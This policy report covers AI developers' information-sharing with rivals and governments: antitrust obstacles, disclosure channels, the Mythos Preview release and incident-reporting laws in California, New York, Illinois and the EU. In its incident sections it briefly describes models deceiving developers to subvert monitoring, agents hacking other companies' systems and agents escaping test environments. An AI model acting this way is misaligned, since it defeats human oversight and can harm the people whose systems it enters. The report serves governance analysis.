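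The sponsors presented their bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, doesn't mention agreements to delay AI, although these are the most contentious part of the bill. Google supported the bill, as did groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

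By mid-September, Congress had added the bill to the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal, which said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Neither report shows that an exemption became law, and antitrust experts were still debating in November whether Congress should create one.

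### The subscriber lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably to Amodei on the day he published. According to Huamani, the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

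The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs face a difficulty because executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he thought the important conversations still lay ahead. But OpenAI had confirmed weeks of private talks with Anthropic and Google, and the plaintiffs may try to find out what the companies said in them. They would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed subscribers. When the Associated Press covered the suit on 19 September, the claims were untested, the nationwide class was only proposed, and the companies had not responded to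 the AP's request for comment.

Whatever its merits, the case shows that a regulator can't remove all the legal risk, because millions of subscribers could still sue even if the Justice Department promises not to.

### What the law deters, and whether guidance would be enough

The amount of safety work the law prevents is hard to measure because, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out, the harm consists largely of collaborations that never happen and so leave no court record. Just Security reports that in off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not collaborating more. This evidence is plausible but weak, because a company that doesn't want to help a rival could also use antitrust law as an excuse. Small companies may find the legal review especially burdensome.

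Competition law doesn't seem to stop the simpler kinds of cooperation. The Forum's members share information about flaws, though their agreement to do so took about a year to prepare, partly because of legal concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models without an exemption. The law more plausibly deters binding standards and detailed exchanges about unreleased models, because lawyers can't easily tell what a court would accept, and it very plausibly deters agreements to pause development.

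Companies currently have little official guidance. US agencies published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them without a replacement in the last weeks of the Biden administration, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours free markets, wants the new version to include clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Lawfare suggests that the agencies could instead say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

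Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would still help. One recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Another worried that an exemption written by Congress would soon become outdated, while guidance is easier to change. A third noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. At least one respondent was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

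The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and did not say how many replied, so their informed opinions can't be treated as a poll of the profession. It also asked specifically about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the experts' resistance to an exemption is weaker evidence of how they would view one that covered only the sharing of warnings.

For sharing flaws and test results, guidance would probably work almost as well as an exemption. Such sharing is usually lawful already, so companies mainly need reassurance, which an official statement could provide quickly. The agencies issued such a statement for cybersecurity in 2014, saying that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Congress still added a statutory exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, so guidance evidently did not satisfy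 everyone.

Guidance is poorly suited to a coordinated pause because it can't overrule the Supreme Court or bind private plaintiffs. A company that relied on a guidance letter would also be taking a large risk, since the next administration might withdraw it. An exemption could solve this, but it would let companies with a commercial interest in the outcome decide when to stop and for how long. A law that required a pause after a failed test, as in Alaga and Schuett's last version, would leave that decision to a public authority. But the law would take longer to pass and would need officials who could judge the tests, whereas companies could use the Banks-Schiff route as soon as they had sent a notice. Neither American guidance nor an American exemption would protect developers from Article 101, so those that sell in Europe would still need the European Commission to accept their agreement.

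## What do developers tell governments before anything has gone wrong?

Competition law is much less of an obstacle when a developer shares information with a government instead of a rival. Rivals shouldn't exchange details such as release dates or cost structures, but Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that a company can give these details to officials without raising antitrust concerns. A government could therefore learn about a model months before the developer's competitors do. How much it learns varies by country and company.

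### What a developer could disclose, and when

In 2023, three leading AI companies promised the British government early access to their models. That same week, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that access might not give officials enough foresight. They proposed that developers voluntarily send officials a "training run report" before training, during training, before release and after release, with each version more complete than the last. Ideally, officials would get one version at least a month before training and another at least a month before release.

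The report would cover the model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it. The developer would list all its tests and their results, including tests for dangerous abilities such as weapon design. It would also give the number and type of chips, the training time and the location. Officials could use these figures to forecast how quickly models would improve. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the reports even if officials could also try the model, because companies can run tests that a government can't, and some facts about a model don't show up in its answers.

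Belfield concentrates on the period before training starts. The companies at the 2024 Seoul summit also promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and to share details that are too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as their home governments. Belfield lists eight things they could disclose:

- when training will start and end
- how much compute it will use
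- what kind of data the model will learn from, including any biological sequences
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it might cross a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and what powers it
- how the company will protect the model from theft and sabotage
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

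Officials can check some of these details against others. More compute and data generally produce a more capable model, so officials could question a company that planned an enormous training run but predicted only a modest improvement.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds rules about who should receive which information. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors also worked, so the scheme partly reflects a developer's view.

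| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Upcoming training runs, training methods, how customers use the model | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near-misses | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, staff screening, and cases where these failed | Governments, participating developers, independent experts |

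Keeping the first category from competitors protects commercial secrets. Developers would receive safety information only if they contributed some, which would give them a reason to join. The first and last categories can overlap, though, because a new training method that makes a model safer could belong in either.

Kolt and colleagues also list four qualities that a government recipient needs: it must keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. Existing agencies with all four are hard to find.

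### The channels in force

The United States used to require developers to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the resulting models, and how the models did in red-team tests, where people try to make a model misbehave. The requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on genetic sequences. It ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

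The main channels now are these:

| Channel | What the developer hands over | When | Compulsory? | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | The model, often with weaker safeguards or none | Before and after release | No | Test it and advise the developer |
| UK AISI testing | Access to the model | Ideally before release | No | Test it, advise and publish |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | Officially not | Assess the model and help choose the partners |
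| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes, for large developers | Read them in confidence; the state can seek fines for violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the EU market | The Act is; the code is optional | Demand information, test, restrict the model, fine the developer |

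**US testing agreements.** OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often remove safeguards for these tests, which lets officials see what a model could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be classified. In autumn 2026 the centre took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

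CAISSI can't stop a release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that the text of the first agreements wasn't public and that the announcement didn't explain what would happen if a company ignored a bad result. CAISSI also looks weak on staffing and independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried in November, called it "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the story, reports that the White House had started getting informal reports from CAISSI's officials. The centre still publishes guidance, though, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

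Companies differed in how they honoured their promise to Britain. According to Haven, by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test models before release, while OpenAI had shared models after launch, and it was unclear whether it had also done so earlier. AISI isn't a regulator, so it exerts influence by advising and by publishing findings, such as its Mythos results.

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether its unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial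 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would therefore not be covered.

Agencies finished the framework in August, but Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details. According to Axios, those companies couldn't scan or photograph the document at the meeting where officials presented it, so some were working from memory. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which relies on American companies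 for most of the leading models.

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but the scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Fable 5 came back after 19 days, once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic thus promised the government an early look at future models partly to get Fable 5 back online.

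OpenAI said in early June that it would comply with the order, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). Later that month it held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The center regularly criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes much the same argument. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that declined to take part.

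California's SB 53 covers a gap in the testing agreements, which don't oblige a company to report on models that only its own staff use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and they are exempt from public records requests. The office doesn't get access to the model and has no power to stop the developer from using it.

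Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Since companies plan their compute in advance, this can give the Commission some warning before training ends. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the EU AI Office their safety framework. For each new model, they also send a report that describes its risks, test results and safeguards and explains why releasing it is acceptable. They can sometimes send the full report up to 15 working days late if they provide an interim one.

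The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of these recipients. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But it may not receive the report until the day of release, and the Mythos case showed how uncertain the rules are for a model that a company doesn't sell.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

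Most leading developers have also published a safety framework, which describes how they will identify and limit severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents on 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. One criterion was how firmly a company promises to share information with governments and other developers:

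| Company | Score | What the framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | To notify a US government body if a model needs more than its second level of protection, and to share dangerous weapons-related abilities with AI safety institutes and others |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 90% | To give the UAE government more detailed information, and to share threat intelligence with industry |
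| Amazon | 75% | To share threats with other developers and government agencies |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | To "aim" to tell "appropriate government authorities" about a model that reaches a critical capability and poses a material risk to public safety |
| OpenAI | 10% | To work with government and industry, without specifying what it would share |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. They typically wrote that they "may" share something, or mentioned outside bodies only as sources of advice.

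These scores measure the wording of the frameworks, which can be quite different from what the companies do. OpenAI scored 10%, although it had been letting the US government test its models since 2024. That score means outsiders couldn't use the framework to hold OpenAI to that practice. Some of the wording may also be out of date. Anthropic, for instance, has since released a new version of its framework that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

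SB 53 may unintentionally encourage developers to write vague frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to notify a named agency at a defined threshold is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may" notify "appropriate" authorities.

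### Who knew what about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 came before the June order, so the company largely decided for itself whom to tell. The organisations it told could do very different things with what they got:

| Who | What they had by late April | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing partners and more than 40 other organisations | The model | Finding and fixing flaws in their own systems |
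| NSA | The model | Judging its abilities directly |
| UK AISI | The model | Testing it independently and publishing the results |
| CISA | A briefing | Preparing for more attacks, without being able to look for flaws itself |
| EU AI Office | Conversations | Asking questions and considering whether EU law applied |
| Everyone else who ran the flawed software | A public announcement without technical details | Waiting for patches |

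Project Glasswing gave the owners of important software a head start, as Anthropic intended. Its weakness was that a company had to guess who needed one. Apple and JPMorganChase have large security teams and could start work at once. A rural hospital has no such team and depends on others to find flaws, write patches and tell it to install them. CISA, which normally helps with that last step, had received only a briefing.

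Access to Mythos Preview within the US government didn't follow an obvious plan. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two were in court. Yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the model within weeks. The Commerce Department kept its testing agreement with Anthropic.

Compulsory reporting seems to have contributed little. If Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview's internal use as a catastrophic risk, it would have had to send California a summary, but such summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it did. Even if it did, the summary would have gone to the state's emergency services office, which couldn't have patched a web browser.

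Parts of the June order seem to respond to these gaps. It directed CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to check reported software flaws, prioritise the most serious and distribute patches. Officials now help to pick the trusted partners, so a developer no longer has to guess alone which ones to choose.

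### The case for telling governments early

The simplest argument for telling governments early is that preparation takes time. Belfield points out that testers who know when a training run will finish can have staff ready, which may shorten the wait before release. Police and cyber agencies can plan for misuse. He also expects early notice to prevent panicky overreaction. The Fable 5 shutdown is some evidence against this, because the Commerce Department used export controls even though its testing centre had an agreement with Anthropic. Early access may not restrain the officials who give the orders, even if it calms the officials who have it.

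A second argument concerns models that would be dangerous just to possess. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. The finished model fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove to another country that every copy is gone. A government could therefore prevent such a model much more easily by acting before training. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, would rather monitor the chips than rely on companies' reports, but his point about timing also applies to reports. Of the current channels, only the EU's compute notice is likely to arrive before a model exists, and it contains very little about danger.

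Governments also know things that developers don't. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A company can't judge by itself whether a model's answer would help a bomb-maker, because the information it would need for comparison is classified.

### Objections

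If a full report on a training run leaked, a spy could learn from it where the computers are and how well the company protects them. Mulani and Whittlestone think a small unit with strict security would be unlikely to leak, and they would limit unredacted reports to a few trusted officials. Belfield suggests publishing only that security is adequate and giving the details to the government. He adds that the largest clusters are getting hard to hide anyway, since their power supplies are visible by satellite. These answers are reasonable for one agency in one country, but they become weaker as more agencies and governments ask for copies.

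Companies worry that disclosure could reveal their costs and release dates to rivals, and details of training data could help copyright holders sue them. Kolt and colleagues propose giving such information only to officials, which deals with most of the worry about rivals. But it creates another problem when officials also decide who gets early access to new models. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller and open-source labs say that a framework drawn up with a handful of large firms could entrench those firms. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could secretly favour political allies.

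CSET thinks the public should see how companies want their models to behave, how they manage risks and who has access to the most advanced capabilities. It accepts that reports of new capabilities may need more careful handling, but warns that too much government secrecy could cause mistrust abroad.

**Agencies may lack the staff to use the information they get.** This objection is harder to answer because the evidence for it keeps accumulating. Haven wrote in 2024 that leading researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year in industry, and CAISSI was still tiny two years later. Mulani and Whittlestone thought three people could run their British pilot, which seems plausible for reading a few reports but not for testing models. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending each kind of information to the agency that already understands it, as happens with nuclear risks. This works less well for dangers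 that no agency has dealt with before, such as a model that evades human control.

A company that must report bad test results might run fewer tests. To address this, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed assuring companies about how officials may use the information, and perhaps giving them some protection from liability. They also preferred to keep reporting voluntary, partly because requiring it might reduce the amount and quality of what companies share.

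This worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and promptly had to shrink the launch. The delay was modest, at about two weeks, but a smaller company in a close race might not want to risk one. The Atlantic Council recommends that the thresholds for reviewing a model not depend on what companies volunteer, since companies may otherwise stop sharing. An agency can follow this advice for a finished model's hacking skills, which it can measure itself, but doing so is much harder for training plans, because before training starts almost everything the agency knows about a model comes from the developer.

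## What must be reported after an incident, to whom and how soon?

Developers have less choice about what they tell officials after a serious incident, at least on paper. Three American states and the EU have passed laws that require reports of certain events, although New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until January 2027.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act, Article 55) |
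|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Closely tracks California | Closely tracks California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
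| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
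| Near-misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | As in California | As in California | No |
| Events inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, depending on whether the model counts as on the market |

### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
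2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Besides the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

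Most of this definition applies only when somebody has been hurt. If spies stole a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer wouldn't have to tell the state, even though the thieves could then run the model without its safeguards. Oddly, the same act's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage.

The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, so it comes closest to covering near-misses. But the model has to deceive its own developer, and lying to the police or a stranger would not qualify. The exception for tests makes sense, because otherwise a company that deliberately looked for deception would have to report its findings as incidents. The law doesn't define "loss of control" or specify how large an increase in risk is "material".

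An incident can be reportable even if the model has never been used outside the company. The state's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use, when it happened, a short description of it and the reasons it qualifies.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

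The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review those reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year, so the public may learn how many incidents there were but not whose models caused them.

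Every frontier developer has to report, but the law sets fines only for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined. Only the attorney general can sue to collect a fine.

California had considered a broader rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting by itself without a user's request. SB 53 replaced it, and the state later said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the new law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, thinks the narrower law was a mistake.

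### New York and Illinois

New York went through a similar change. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in 2025, also counted as incidents some events that merely provided evidence of increased risk. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed the same model in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes a common template emerging among the states.

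The biggest difference is how soon developers must report. Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This makes it harder for a company to wait until it has finished investigating. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and a company could argue that it hadn't discovered one until it was sure.

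Since the definitions are so similar, from January 2027 a developer covered by all three laws will in practice have 72 hours to report an incident, even where California allows more time. It will also have to notify several offices about the same event. Illinois alone requires two copies of the report, one for its emergency management agency and one for its attorney general.

Illinois adds two other ways to find out about problems. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, as they already do in California, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They will also need independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the audits won't begin until 2028. An auditor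 might notice an incident that a company did not report, whereas the other two states rely more on the company or a whistleblower to report it.

### The EU's rule

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
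- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers many harms that are too small to meet California's. Suppose a terrorist used a model's advice to make a chemical weapon and injured twenty people. The developer would probably have to report this in the EU, because the model indirectly led to serious harm. It probably wouldn't have to in California, because the attack injured fewer than 50 people and nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it.

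Article 55 requires developers to track and document serious incidents, and to report them along with possible corrective measures. The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" means, but the code of practice does:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
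| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Developers get less time to report a hack than a death because a hack can spread while the company is still writing its report. After the first report, the developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. American state laws don't require this sequence of reports. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but doesn't have to.

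Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. A company that hasn't signed still has to obey Article 55, but it can argue about what counts as undue delay.

The five-day category has a weaker legal basis than the others because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that the European Commission's guidance includes such breaches but isn't binding. They think the Act arguably doesn't cover a break-in that causes no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights or serious damage to property. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office anyway.

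If a developer had a serious accident internally with an unreleased model, it could reasonably doubt whether the Act applied at all, and so whether it had to report the accident to the AI Office. Mythos Preview raised the same doubt about the Act.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers many events that the state laws miss, because a control incident doesn't have to hurt anyone or affect anyone outside the company. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to businesses that use such agents.

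Reporting, the last of the guidance's five stages, consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly. The owner of a computer that an agent broke into needs technical details quickly to fix the vulnerability and check for damage. Officials may need to warn other possible victims or work out whether several incidents are connected. The public can usually wait longer for an account, especially if it would reveal an unpatched vulnerability.

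NIST, NSA and CISA also want companies to prepare for incident reporting. Companies should set criteria for recognising control incidents and near-misses, score their severity, practise reporting in drills, and create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. The channel matters because a victim may notice an intrusion before the developer does, and has no access to the developer's logs. The agencies left severity scores for future work, so two companies could rate the same event differently.

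The practices are voluntary. The NSA (2026) says that it and the other agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them, but no agency can fine a company simply for ignoring them. Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. For example, a victim could cite it in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The state would have to adopt a regulation to do this. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead of California's, but failing to meet it would violate California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on developers that choose to follow it.

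The same event can fall under one set of rules and not another. These hypothetical cases show how:

| Event | California | EU | October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report required | Report within five days under the code | Not a control incident, since no agent caused it |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers during a test but does little damage | No report required | Disputed | Control incident |
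| A model in ordinary use tricks its developer and turns off monitoring | Report if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Report only if it leads to a listed harm | Control incident |
| An agent looks for a way out of its test environment, and staff stop it in time | No report required, unless it deceived the developer as in the case above | No report required | Probably a near-miss |

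Even the federal agencies describe control incidents inconsistently. The NSA's press release says they involve "real-world impacts", but the guidance includes incidents that affect no external party. A company that read only the press release might ignore an agent that had bypassed internal controls without affecting anyone else's computers.

### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took a much harder tone that same month. Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They said this in the week that Anthropic's test model and its visa applications became the task force's first case, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

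The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, is responsible for building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

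That list is very broad. People jailbreak popular models constantly, so the Frontier Model Forum's worry about too many reports applies here. The system will need a threshold, which the task force could borrow from the October guidance or write itself. The system also puts a Pentagon official in charge of receiving sensitive reports from Anthropic, despite the Pentagon's legal dispute with the company.

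It's hard to find a law that makes disclosure compulsory, although the White House said it was. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, Stan reports. President Trump has called the accord he signed with AI executives in September "morally binding", which doesn't mean it is legally binding. Six weeks after the task force's warning, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their agents break out.

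The government can still put pressure on a company that stays silent. It can use export controls, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. The FTC, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead the task force, can also act against a company that misleads customers by concealing known dangers, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain for Reuters in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* A company may therefore have good reasons to obey the task force, but it can't look up what it has to report or by when, and a court would struggle to decide whether it had complied.

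### Federal laws written for other purposes

Some incidents already trigger federal or state disclosure rules that are not specific to AI. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when certain kinds of their personal data leak, and federal laws add duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.

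A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will also require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The detailed regulation was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

These rules mostly require the organisation whose systems or data are affected to report the incident. A hospital hacked by an AI agent would report the intrusion, but it might not know that an agent was responsible or whose model it was. The developer could work that out from its logs but might not have to report it to anyone. Merken and Scarcella describe the same gap for alarming behaviour that a company finds in testing. Without a data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or industry-specific trigger, the company may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

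In September, Congress was considering two kinds of bill that bear on this gap. One would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. The other, under discussion in the Senate, would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions. Only the first would create a general duty to report incidents, because the second would not specify when companies must provide information without being asked.

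### Who is responsible, and what happens to a report

On 14 May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. NIST published their views as Internal Report 8621 around the start of November. The summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists work still to be done, including clarifying how model developers, deployers and users should coordinate and divide their responsibilities. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for developers.

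One incident can involve several organisations. A developer may train the model, a software company may build an agent with it, and a bank may run that agent on its own computers. The state laws require the developer to report, but the bank may have the only complete record of what the agent did. If the bank doesn't tell the developer, the developer's deadline may never start. The same problem arises when an outside lab tests the model, since the lab may see an incident first.

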